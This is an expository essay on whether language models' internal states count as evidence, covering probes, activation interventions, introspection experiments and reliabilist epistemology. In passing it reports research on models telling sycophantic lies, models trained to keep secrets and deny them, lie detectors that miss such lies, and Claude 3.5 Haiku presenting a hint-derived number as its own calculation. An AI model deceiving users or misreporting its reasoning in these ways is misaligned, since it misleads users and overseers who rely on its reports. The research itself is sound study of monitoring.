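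The visible text may also contain as much information as the activations. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined a model 48 tokens into its reasoning, before it had stated an answer. A probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that counted words in the prompt and those 48 tokens. But a language model trained on the same text was a stronger baseline than the word counts, and overall the activations did not outperform every text-based predictor. In contrast, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), which used probes to predict such things as whether a model would change its answer to a trivia question, found that the words and lengths of the questions and answers were almost useless for prediction.

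### A verdict that never reaches the answer

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, some logical premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed, and each of the others contained one change that broke the logic, such as an added "not". The model answered "YES" every time. A probe of its internal states nevertheless distinguished the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, even for patterns of argument absent from the probe's training data. A method based on shared words reached only 0.76. The probe scored 0.90 on 73 invalid conclusions that had almost exactly the same words as the valid ones in a different order.

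The model lost the information at the last step, when it chose between "YES" and "NO". It picked the word with the higher score, so its answer depended only on whether the difference between the scores, called the margin, was above zero. The margin was generally higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89, but it was above zero for invalid ones too. Subtracting a fixed number from every margin raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect.

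Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers have called hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output probabilities. In an 8-billion-weight model, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's. They also found that when models write their answers freely, ten simple features of the visible answer can predict correctness as well as a probe. When the task was to track an ant's position over many moves, neither the probe nor the margin did much better than chance, so there was probably no verdict to find.

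### Truth, flattery and lies

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how far truth probes transfer in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on any one of five types of statement (definitions, observable facts, logic, fiction or ethics) worked well on the other four. But these probes were hardly better than guessing at detecting sycophantic lies. To collect such lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again for a supposed expert who preferred a different answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched to that answer.

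A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together, including the sycophantic lies, detected those lies too, so the information was present and the narrower probes had missed it. Posttraining seems to have made it harder to find, because probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies before posttraining and 0.62 afterwards. This is a problem for an observer, who would most want a warning when a model is telling users what they want to hear.

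Probes for lying are harder to check than probes for correctness, because researchers need to know what the model believed and can't just look up the right answer. Cooney and colleagues point out that this check is circular, since finding out what a model believes when it says something else is already a form of lie detection. They trained 13 models to keep secrets that were visible in the models' written reasoning. One model, for example, reasoned that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had median accuracies of 81% to 85% on lies that models told on instruction, but only 50% to 65% on these trained lies. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 82%, partly because the researchers had selected secrets that the reasoning revealed.

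### The same prediction with different evidence behind it

Even a perfect reading of what a model predicts does not show how much evidence supports the prediction. Suppose one coin has come up heads once in 2 tosses and another 20 times in 40. If every bias was equally likely at the start, the probability that the next toss is heads after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.5 for both coins. After one more head, it rises to 0.6 for the first coin but only to 0.51 for the second.

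Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, call the current prediction the content of a belief, and the number of new observations it is worth the belief's weight. They tested nine open models with 8 to 397 billion weights. Some prompts contained a full record of 64 tosses, and others gave only the number of heads and tails. (The researchers also set predictions in other ways, such as by stating a probability.) They then added the same 16 new tosses and measured how far the prediction moved. The weight of a belief is

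weight = m × a/S

where m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final prediction still depends on the old proportion of heads, and S is how strongly it depends on the new one. For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so the weight is 16 × 4, or 64.

The record and the summary contain the same evidence about the coin, but most models responded to them differently. The researchers picked out records and summaries that had led to almost identical predictions. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the new tosses then moved predictions based on the summary 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as those based on the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, predictions based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as those based on the summary, and in the remaining model both moved about equally. Across all nine models, 64 tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 tosses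 when given as a record and 9 to 151 when given as a summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

The difference nearly vanished when models reasoned in writing first. Three of them wrote down the old counts and added the new ones, and the 64 tosses then carried the weight of 58 to 67 tosses, whether presented as a summary or a record. Li and colleagues propose that a model keeps no count of the evidence for its answer and makes a new estimate from the text each time. Of the commercial models they tried, GPT-6 Sol gave the summary less weight than the record, while Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both a weight of about 64 tosses.

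If this proposal is right, the evidence for the model's prediction about the coin is mostly in the prompt, and no internal state adequately sums it up. The familiarity state is different, because it results from training and the model has no text to reread. It may be more like remembering that Ibsen was born in Skien after forgetting how one learned it. The experiment doesn't show how much new evidence it should take to outweigh such a state.

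### A classifier that checks its neighbours

Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, tried to build justification into a system directly. They started from the traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief, but dropped the requirement of truth because a system can't usually check it. They treated a network's output as its belief, and took the output to be justified if training examples that produce similar activations have the same label. Their "epistemic classifier" has four steps:

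1. The network predicts a label for a new image, such as "stop sign".
2. In each of a few chosen layers, the program finds the training images whose activations lie within a set distance of the new image's activations.
3. The program collects the labels of all these images. If any layer has no image that close, it treats the whole collection as empty.
4. It reports "I know" if "stop sign" is the only label it has collected, "I may know" if there are other labels as well, and "I don't know" if "stop sign" isn't among them.

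On ordinary images of handwritten digits, one version of the epistemic classifier labeled 59% "I know" and classified 99.7% of those correctly. The researchers then altered the images to make the network misclassify them. A standard method, which accepts an output if the network's confidence is high, accepted 85% of the altered images, and fewer than 3% of those were classified correctly. The epistemic classifier accepted none. It did less well on altered traffic signs, where it still labeled 14% "I know" and got nearly all of those wrong.

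Virani and colleagues deny that high average accuracy justifies an individual output, so their notion of justification isn't process reliabilism. They require support from particular examples, which is closer to the view that a belief needs evidence. However, if the training labels repeat a common mistake, the neighbours' labels will agree and the program will output "I know" for a wrong answer.

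Unlike version A of the model in the example, this system keeps its training examples, so it can search part of its training history. But the network assigns the label before the search begins, and would assign the same one if the search found nothing. The neighbours can justify accepting the label, but the network doesn't base the label on them.

Virani and colleagues built on earlier methods that also looked for neighbours in a network's layers, and they admit that the search becomes impractical for large networks. The more recent probes do a similar job with far fewer computing resources, because they store a single direction instead of every training example. The disadvantage is that a linear probe scores any input, including one unlike anything in its training.

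### What entitles a user to rely on an output

Smart, James and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* that people who rely on machine learning are in effect already reliabilists. They compare a network trained on millions of bird photographs to Feldman's expert birdwatcher, who can't fully explain how she recognises a flycatcher but whose belief is justified because she is reliable. The comparison holds only for the conditions in which the network is reliable, and a method that works in some conditions can fail in others. Dragonflies, for example, find water by the polarised light it reflects, but they get stuck in pools of oil because oil polarises light even more.

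In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) develops this idea into a theory he calls computational reliabilism. On this theory, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. Durán looks for signs of reliability outside the algorithm's inner workings, including its technical performance, the scientific knowledge and expert judgement that went into it, and its acceptance by a scientific community. We trust microscopes for similar reasons. They follow the laws of optics, trained people use them, and other scientists can challenge what those people report.

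Defenders of transparency think a person also needs to know how the algorithm reached its output. Durán describes how the BenevolentAI system suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Researchers could see in its database that the drug acts on a protein linked to the virus's entry into cells. They could also see why similar drugs were likely to be less effective. They could check these reasons against what biologists already knew, which they could not have done with only a record of the system's past successes.

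Durán's main example against transparency is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. It had an AUROC of 0.95 on about 1,850 photographs. AUROC measures ranking, though Durán takes the figure to mean that the network classified about 95% of the photographs correctly. He argues that nobody could justifiably believe that someone is a criminal on this basis, and that defending the network's outputs by pointing to the functions inside it would be circular. His conclusion about the network is surely right, but the example is less damaging to transparency than he suggests. If an inspection had shown that the network was responding to differences in how the photographs were taken, that would have been an excellent reason to reject its outputs. Durán mentions in a footnote that a defender of transparency could look for such problems.

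Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, gives a more general reason for wanting access to a network's internal workings. Training can produce many networks that do equally well on a test but behave differently in use, and kinds of cases that are rare in the test may be more common in the world. For example, the results on writers' birthplaces can't show whether version A or version C of the model will do worse on politicians. Scientists can say when a mercury thermometer will fail because they understand why mercury rises, but they can rarely predict a large network's failures in this way. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such networks, but he argues that a test record, or a comparison with instruments or human experts, is not enough to explain why.

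Durán can reply that his indicators include much more than test results. For example, someone who knows that version C's raters couldn't check the answers has a reason to distrust that version without examining its internal states.

Methods for reading a model's internal states also have to be reliable. In *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, Oh (2024) lists studies in which popular methods for explaining a network's outputs were unstable, or did no better than guessing about its behaviour. Oh still defends such methods, drawing on computational reliabilism to argue that an approximate explanation can be valuable if researchers test it. A user who trusts an answer because a probe gave it a high score is relying on the probe's record, so this kind of transparency depends on reliability too.

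### Users and stakes

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) object that computational reliabilism leaves out the person who forms the belief. Suppose a rescue robot's screen displays "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The algorithm and the output are the same, but the novice's way of forming beliefs is less reliable. So we can't say whether the process is reliable until we know who is using it.

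Schmidt and Blatt also think that the required reliability depends on the moral stakes. The familiarity state in the nationality test coincided with right answers 90% of the time, which might be enough for a quiz but not for a police officer sending the robot into a suspected bomb laboratory. They want independent bodies to certify such systems because most users can't assess the systems themselves.

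Smart and colleagues treat stakes differently. They accept that reliability can justify believing an output, but hold that some uses need a separate moral justification, with people and procedures in place to check what the system does. This avoids an odd consequence of Schmidt and Blatt's view, that a justified belief could become unjustified just because more depended on it. We could say instead that the officer's belief is as well justified as the quiz player's, but she shouldn't act on it without checking. In practice, the two views would often lead to the same precautions.

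### Evidence for the user but not for the model

All of these theories are about what justifies a person's belief, and a state can count as evidence under them even if it plays no part in the model's answers. In Qwen3-0.6B, for example, the probe's reading is excellent evidence for researchers about whether a conclusion follows from the premises. But the model answers "YES" whatever the reading is, so the state doesn't support its answer even in the thin sense.

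Lyons also counts what a thinker could base a belief on, so the model may still have evidence. Given four worked examples, the model's answers do vary with the validity of the conclusion. If we let answers stand in for beliefs, the verdict might be evidence that the model has but doesn't normally use. That description would be harder to defend if the verdict had no effect on the margin and only a probe could find it.

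Developers could also connect a probe to the output, so that the model declines to answer whenever the probe's score is low. The state would then control the output because people had found that it indicates right answers. On Dretske's account of learning, this is the kind of history that version A has and version B lacks, except that the developers did the learning. Someone who thinks Truetemp's belief is unjustified may say that the model is in the same position, because it also has a tested device that it knows nothing about.

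## Studies that alter internal states: whether the output depends on them

A probe reads a state without changing it, so it can't show whether the model would have answered differently without that state. To find out, researchers change the state and run the model again. A similar test applies to whether a person's belief is based on their reasons. Arthur, for example, had good reasons for his belief, but his wishes would have led him to hold it anyway, so those reasons weren't his grounds.

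### How an intervention works

Researchers run the model on a question and record its activations at one layer. They then run it again on the same text but change the activations at that layer, and the later layers compute the output from the changed values. Since the text is the same in both runs, any difference in the output is due to the change.

The change can take several forms. Let h again be the list of activations, and let d be a direction of length 1 that researchers have linked to some property, such as a name's being familiar. They can strengthen the state by adding a multiple of d, where α sets the strength:

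h<sub>new</sub> = h + αd

They can remove the state by subtracting the part of h that lies along d:

h<sub>new</sub> = h − (h · d)d

If h is (3, 3) and d is (0.6, 0.8), then h · d is 4.2, and subtracting 4.2d from h leaves (0.48, −0.36), which has no component along d. Researchers can also copy activations from one run into another, which they call activation patching. For example, they could copy the activations from a question about Michael Jordan into a run on a question about Michael Batkin.

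In the toy version of the model, a familiar name gives the familiarity state an activation of 3, and the model answers. If researchers set the state to 0, the sum at the "I don't know" unit rises from −1 to 2 and the model declines. If they set it to 3 for an unfamiliar name, the model answers a question it would have declined. If the weight linking the state to the "I don't know" unit were 0, neither change would affect the output, and the state couldn't be a ground for answering, however well it predicted right answers.

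The test can miss a ground when there is more than one. Suppose a traveller believes her train leaves at nine because she read it in the timetable and heard it from a guard. She would still believe it if she had never met the guard, though her belief rests partly on what he said. Researchers who remove one state from a model and see no change in the output may also need to remove any states that can substitute for it.

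One thing can also depend on another without being based on it. Suppose a man reads that his bank has failed, spills hot coffee on his foot in alarm, and comes to believe that his foot hurts. His belief depends on the news but isn't based on it. Similarly, a large enough change to a model's activations will disturb almost any output, so careful studies also include random changes of the same size for comparison.

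### Familiarity states and invented answers

*Do I Know This Entity?* applied this method to names. The researchers asked the small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a few active directions out of a very large set, to find directions that were active for one group but not the other. They scored each direction by the difference between the two groups, so one active for 90% of known names and 5% of unknown names would score 0.85. They chose the directions with the highest minimum score across the four types of name, which excluded directions that worked only for films, for example.

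The "unknown" direction was active for a misspelt "Michael Joordan" and for a film called *20 Angry Men*. To test its effect, the researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to Gemma 2 2B and altered its activations at the end of each name and on the tokens just after the question. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the model decline almost every question. When they changed the weights so that no part of the model could produce this direction, the model declined much less often. Strengthening the "known" direction had a smaller effect, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. As a control, the researchers strengthened ten random directions. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

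So declining depends on these states. But the added activations were about twice as large as the model's usual activations at that point, so the experiment shows what the states can do more clearly than how much they normally contribute. Removing the "unknown" direction is better evidence of their normal contribution because it adds nothing unusual.

The results fit the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where known names switch off a default refusal, and wrongly switching it off led to the invented answer about Andrej Karpathy. Such a mistake doesn't by itself make familiarity an arbitrary trigger, since good evidence can mislead, as it did when Dina had good reason to believe a member of staff who turned out to be wrong. The Gemma experiments also give some reason to treat familiarity as fallible evidence. The researchers defined "known" by the model's own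 success, not by fame, so the state indicates something relevant to whether the model should answer, and it does so for several types of name. Because the autoencoders had learned from the model before posttraining, the state must already have existed when developers trained the model to decline. Posttraining apparently connected an existing indicator to a new behaviour, which is roughly what happens in version A.

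Another finding complicates this picture by showing that the state helps to control recall as well as indicating whether recall will work. To recall a fact, the model uses attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and some of these heads fetch facts from the end of the name. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made these heads attend less to the name, even when the name was famous, and strengthening the "known" direction made them attend more. In this respect, the state resembles focusing one's eyes more than a witness's report, because focusing makes sight more reliable but isn't a reason to believe anything in particular.

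The same states also slightly affected the model's answers when researchers asked whether it was sure it knew a name. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names, and strengthening the "known" direction made it lean further. The states therefore affect more than one kind of output, which makes it a little more plausible that they belong to the whole model.

### Asking a model about a state that researchers have planted

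Lyons requires that thinkers be able to detect their evidence and appreciate how it bears on the truth. Interventions can also test the detection part, because researchers who have planted a state in a model know what it should detect.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for saying that a model's description of an internal state shows introspection:

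- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** the description would have been different if the state had been. A model may correctly describe its own architecture only because training taught it the sentence.
- **Internality:** the state doesn't influence the description by way of the model's earlier output. A model that infers an obsession with bread from having mentioned bread six times fails this condition.
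- **Metacognitive representation:** the model registers that it is in the state before describing it. If researchers merely push a model towards the word "love", it may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without having recognised anything.

Lindsey obtained an activation pattern for a concept such as dust by recording a model's activations on a prompt about dust and subtracting its average activations on prompts about other words. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into it, injected the pattern and asked whether it noticed anything. A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, identified the concept correctly and wrote coherently. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

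Given these figures, a report is much more informative than its absence. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of all trials. Even if the true false-alarm rate is 3%, about the highest plausible rate after 100 trials without a false alarm, a report raises the probability of an injection from 50% to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.03), or 87%. The lack of a successful report lowers it only to about 45%.

Lindsey also tested less interesting explanations. Injections might simply make a model more likely to say "yes", but they had no such effect on unrelated questions whose answer was no. An injection might also have made the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as dust, and claiming to detect a thought would have let it do so. To check this, Lindsey told the model it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Random patterns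 had to be much stronger before the model detected them at all, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean", but added that the ocean was calm. The concept had affected its words without the model recognising it. In successful trials, the model often claimed that the thought felt intense or out of place, which the experiment could not confirm. Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown the fourth criterion directly. He tested only models that preceded Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rates may not hold for later ones.

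In another experiment, he inserted an unsuitable word, "bread", into the model's own reply. In its next turn, the model described the word as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that word, the model described the word as intended. It seems to have used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own, so the injection led to a wrong judgement. This is closer to relying on evidence than the ocean case is, because the earlier state influenced a judgement about something other than that state.

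### Injections the model has to look back for

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection continued while the model was answering. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model anyone can download, was processing the first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the injection and asked the model whether there had been one. The text of the first exchange was fixed, so the injection couldn't change its wording. To detect the injection, the model had to use information stored from that exchange.

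The model gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so it seemed to detect nothing. When the researchers added a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, these probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%.

The researchers used the "logit lens", which converts activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" rose to nearly 100% in the later layers, then dropped sharply in the final two or three. So when an injected model answered "no", information indicating "yes" was present inside it but had little effect on the answer, like Qwen3-0.6B's verdict on whether a conclusion followed.

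The model's later layers also carried information about which concept it was. Perfectly identifying one of nine equally likely concepts would provide 3.17 bits, where one bit halves the possibilities. The highest figure was 1.66 bits. With the same prompt, the model's preferred choice was almost always right for "programming" but never for "cats" or "bread".

The controls are less reassuring than in Lindsey's study. Injections hardly affected answers to questions with obvious answers, but they shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In several conditions, these shifts were larger than those on the question about injection. Detection also depended on wording in strange ways. The best accuracy, 84%, came from a vague question preceded by meaningless filler text. The explanatory document that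 helped Qwen reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75% to 38%. If irrelevant text changes a state's effect on an answer this much, the model is unlikely to understand that state.

### Detecting a change and locating it

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) changed the task so that a model was less likely to pass just by tending to answer "yes". They showed three small models ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one token or none, and asked for the label of the altered token or the answer "none". They counted only the first word of the answer, so a model couldn't work out the answer from its own text. Guessing among the labels would be right 10% of the time.

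| Model | Right label after an injection | "None" when there was no injection | Lowest "none" score for any set of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% | 13% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% | 50% |

The last column shows that the ability is fragile. When the labels were digits in a random order, LLaMA-3.1-8B's output indicated an injection in 87% of the trials that had none. The first column is a favourable estimate because the researchers kept only the concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials.

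Zou and colleagues separated two parts of the mechanism by patching attention heads. When they replaced the outputs of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call gate heads, with values from a run without an injection, the models became more likely to answer "none". One or two "router" heads in a later layer helped select the label. When the researchers redirected the router heads' attention to a different token, the models most often gave that token's label instead. When the gate heads received activations from one injection and the router heads received them from another, the models usually gave the label that matched the router heads. But when the gate heads received normal activations, the models often answered "none" even though the router heads had the injection's location.

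This is a fairly detailed account of how a change inside a model leads to a report of that change, but some critics think it describes something other than introspection. Zou and colleagues cite an argument by Singh and others that a general anomaly detector could produce the behaviour, and that introspection requires a separate process directed at the model's own states. A state can cause a report without the model having privileged access to that state. A car's dashboard light, for example, responds to a fault inside the car, but nobody supposes that the car has access to its own condition in the way people have access to their thoughts.

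Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly and introspecting aren't alternatives. On Lindsey's criteria, a model that detects an internal change has introspected it if its report depends on the change, isn't inferred from the model's earlier output and doesn't just translate the change into words. The task was designed with the last condition in mind, since an injected concept such as dust doesn't resemble the label "6". This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts the criteria, but the critics are asking for "privileged" access, which may mean that the model has a route to its states that outsiders lack, or that it knows them better than outsiders do. The experiments give some support to the first claim, because someone reading only the text couldn't detect the injection, but not to the second, because a researcher who can record the activations can identify an injection far more reliably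 than these models do.

The dispute over privileged access matters less than it may seem for deciding what counts as evidence. Even if a model has privileged access to its pattern for dust, that access gives it no reason to believe anything about dust, just as hearing his tone clearly gives Truetemp no reason to believe anything about the temperature.

### Whether a stated reason was the real one

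Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied reports about reasons for a choice. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, and the right choice was the object with the higher value of

U = Σ p<sub>i</sub> × (x<sub>i</sub> − min<sub>i</sub>)/(max<sub>i</sub> − min<sub>i</sub>)

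where p<sub>i</sub> is the weight for an attribute, and the fraction places the object's value x<sub>i</sub> on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose Samsa's weight for price is −3 and his weight for capacity is 2. A machine at 0.2 on price and 0.5 on capacity scores −0.6 + 1.0, or 0.4. A machine at 0.6 and 0.9 scores −1.8 + 1.8, or 0, so he should buy the first.

The training included only choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices. After 1,000 training steps, the inferred weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but only about 0.25 with the stated ones. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to make the choices before it could accurately say what they depended on.

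Atkinson and colleagues then looked for evidence that accurate reports came from the same internal process as the choices. They made 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose almost equally well, but only one gave accurate reports. For each model, they estimated how much each part of its added training contributed to choices and how much it contributed to reports, then compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions, and 0 that the patterns were unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the models that reported accurately, but on layer 49 in the others.

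Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing basing in the ordinary sense, because it checks whether the ground a model gives is the one it used. The evidence is still indirect, and a similarity of 0.34 leaves much of the two processes unshared. Some of the difference may also reflect longer training, since all of the accurate models were built on the version with 3,000 training steps and all of the others on the version with 1,000.

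In a simpler case, a model's stated reasons omit a hint that it used. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required finding the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate, and multiplying the result by 5. The prompt mentioned that the user had got 4 as the final answer. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as a cosine it had calculated. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the supposed cosine changed with it. On a problem involving the square root of 64, the model got 8 for the root whatever answer the user suggested. The written reasons looked equally good in both problems, and only changing the hint showed which ones the answer was based on.

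### Dependence without support

An output can depend completely on a state that gives it no support. If a surgeon muted Truetemp's tone, his beliefs about the temperature would stop, and if she played him a different tone, they would change. The itch about Sacagawea would pass the same test. If the disk fault in version B had connected answering to commas, adding a comma to a question would make the model answer and deleting it would make the model decline, as dependably as any effect in the Gemma experiments. When researchers induced Gemma to invent facts about Wilson Brown, the invented answer depended on a state they had set without regard to the truth.

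Interventions can therefore rule out a proposed ground, but they can't show that a ground is good. They also can't distinguish version A from version B, because the two have identical numbers.

Researchers could learn more by testing how a state's effect varies with other information. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions when they switch the familiarity state on and 10% when they switch it off, a difference of 80 percentage points. They then add a warning that the questions are about unknown people who share famous people's names. If the model treats familiarity as evidence, the warning should work as a defeater and reduce the difference, perhaps to 20 points, while a warning of similar length about spelling should not reduce it. Researchers would need to compare the differences, not just the answer rates, because a warning might make the model decline more often in general without changing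 the effect of familiarity. If the difference stayed at 80 points whatever the model read, the state would look much more like a trigger, even if it usually led to the right behavior.

To tell versions A and C apart, developers could instead train new models on questions for which familiar names usually go with confident but wrong answers. Version A's procedure checks the facts, so it should no longer build the link, while version C's procedure still would. This test would show whether the state gained its influence because it indicated the truth, which can't be learned by changing a finished model's activations.

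### The feeling that a conclusion follows

People also have internal signals that affect what they conclude without being premises. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea discusses Paul Boghossian's example of a man who finds himself concluding that there is much suffering in the world whenever he thinks that he is having fun. The first thought causes the second because of its content, but the second doesn't seem to him to follow. Shea suggests that ordinary inferences come with a feeling of reliability, which this one lacks.

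Psychologists have found that before people recall a fact, they often have a "feeling of knowing" that predicts whether they will succeed. If it is missing, they may try another way of remembering. This feeling is probably the closest human counterpart of the familiarity state. Such feelings are useful but far from perfect. They depend heavily on how easily an answer comes to mind, which is why so many people are sure of the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem, that the ball costs 10 cents.

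On Shea's account, the premises of an inference produce both an inclination to draw the conclusion and a feeling that the inference is reliable. The feeling doesn't cause the inclination, but it affects whether the person draws the conclusion, how confident she is and whether she stops to think. She can have the feeling without having the concept of reliability. Shea says the feeling plays this part "while not amounting to a piece of evidence", and that the only standard for judging it is how well it tracks reliability. It can still be wrong, because it represents the inference as reliable.

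This allows for a state that is neither evidence nor an arbitrary trigger. Familiarity could be a signal that regulates answering, and it would be wrong in the Karpathy case because it let the model answer when it didn't have the answer. On Shea's account, such a signal differs from Truetemp's tone because experience adjusts it. For example, students who at first affirm the consequent come to feel uneasy about it after enough corrected exercises. Version A's link, unlike version B's, has a history of such adjustment.

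Version C is harder to exclude than one might expect. Shea lists contradictions and failed expectations among the experiences that shape the feeling, but he thinks other people's reactions may matter most. Someone who grows up among people who confidently repeat false stories could feel secure in drawing conclusions from them, much as version C readily answers questions about politicians. But each later correction may weaken that person's feeling a little, which can't happen to a link stored in fixed weights.

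## Tests under changed conditions: reliable cue or shortcut

The success rate of a link stored in fixed weights can change when users ask different questions, even though the link itself stays the same. Version C of the model is right 85% of the time across all familiar names but only 40% about politicians, and which figure matters depends on how we describe the model's process. Reliabilists face this problem, known as the generality problem, with every belief.

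### Which process has to be reliable

In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of a window and forms the belief that there is a maple tree near the house. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, so they have no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and hers belongs to many types. She is using vision, which is fairly reliable in general. She is also judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, which is a very good guide to maples. And because window glass is solid, she is identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people are usually bad at.

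Conee and Feldman want a general rule that picks out which type of process matters. The rule must be principled, because otherwise reliabilists could decide whether a belief is justified and then choose a type to match. It must also have plausible implications about which beliefs are justified. And it can't rely on notions such as good evidence. Someone could sort all processes into "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", but the result would be a theory of evidence that is reliabilist only in name.

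Everyday categories don't provide such a rule. A quick glance can show that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has, so "believing something after a quick glance" covers both justified and unjustified beliefs. Conee and Feldman think the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak". They add that reliabilists must say in which situations a process has to succeed. For the sake of argument, they accept William Alston's suggestion that it has to succeed in a wide range of situations of the sort we typically encounter.

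### Water behind the birds

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "waterbird" if the background has water and "landbird" if it doesn't. Researchers test it on three sets of pictures, each with 1,000 waterbirds and 1,000 landbirds.

| Set of pictures | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on land | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 950 | 950 | 95% |
| Backgrounds chosen at random | 500 | 500 | 50% |
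| Backgrounds mostly swapped | 50 | 50 | 5% |

In the ordinary photographs, water is 19 times as common behind waterbirds as behind landbirds, so it is strong evidence of a waterbird on any account of evidence based on observed frequencies. When the backgrounds are random, water is not evidence of either kind of bird. When they are swapped, it is strong evidence of a landbird, at least for an observer who knows about the swap.

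A real classifier is more likely to use the background together with the bird, which makes the fault easier to miss. Suppose it correctly identifies 99% of birds on their usual background and 55% of birds on other backgrounds. It would score 96.8% on the ordinary photographs (0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 55%) and 77% on the random backgrounds (0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 55%). Anyone who saw only the first score would think it was very good at recognising birds.

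### Describing a process by its evidence or its steps

Juan Comesaña proposes to solve the generality problem by describing a process as believing p on the basis of evidence e. For the classifier, the process would be outputting "waterbird" on the basis of water. This description includes the shortcut, which "recognising birds" would leave out. But it doesn't specify which of the three sets of pictures to use, and it may be too narrow.

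Wallbridge (2016), in *Solving the Current Generality Problem*, imagines Henry driving through a district that he knows is full of fake barns. He doesn't know that the fakes are all green and the real barns all red. He sees a red barn and believes that there is a red barn in the field. In that district, whatever looks like a red barn is one, so his belief passes Comesaña's test. Wallbridge thinks the belief is clearly unjustified, because Henry would have taken a green fake for a real barn just as readily. However, Henry's knowledge that there are fakes nearby might be a defeater, which would explain this verdict by itself.

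Wallbridge's own solution divides a belief into parts that rest on different reasons. Suppose a man sees £200 on the kitchen table. Later he sees Sam, a friend of his housemate Tina, arrive with an oddly shaped box, and then he hears an electric guitar from Tina's room. He concludes that Tina has bought a guitar from Sam for £200. If there had been £400 on the table, he would have had reason to believe in a different price, but not in a different seller or instrument. Wallbridge requires the link between each reason and the part of the belief it supports to be reliable. Henry's belief fails this requirement because looking like a barn is not a reliable sign of being one in that district.

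A stricter multi-type view also tests broader versions of each link. If someone recognises one shade of red perfectly but misjudges every other shade, her judgement about that shade would pass a narrow test but fail a broad one. For the classifier, a broad test would cover all the birds and backgrounds it was likely to be given. The classifier might pass on a stretch of coast where nearly all the waterbirds are on water, but fail in a zoo.

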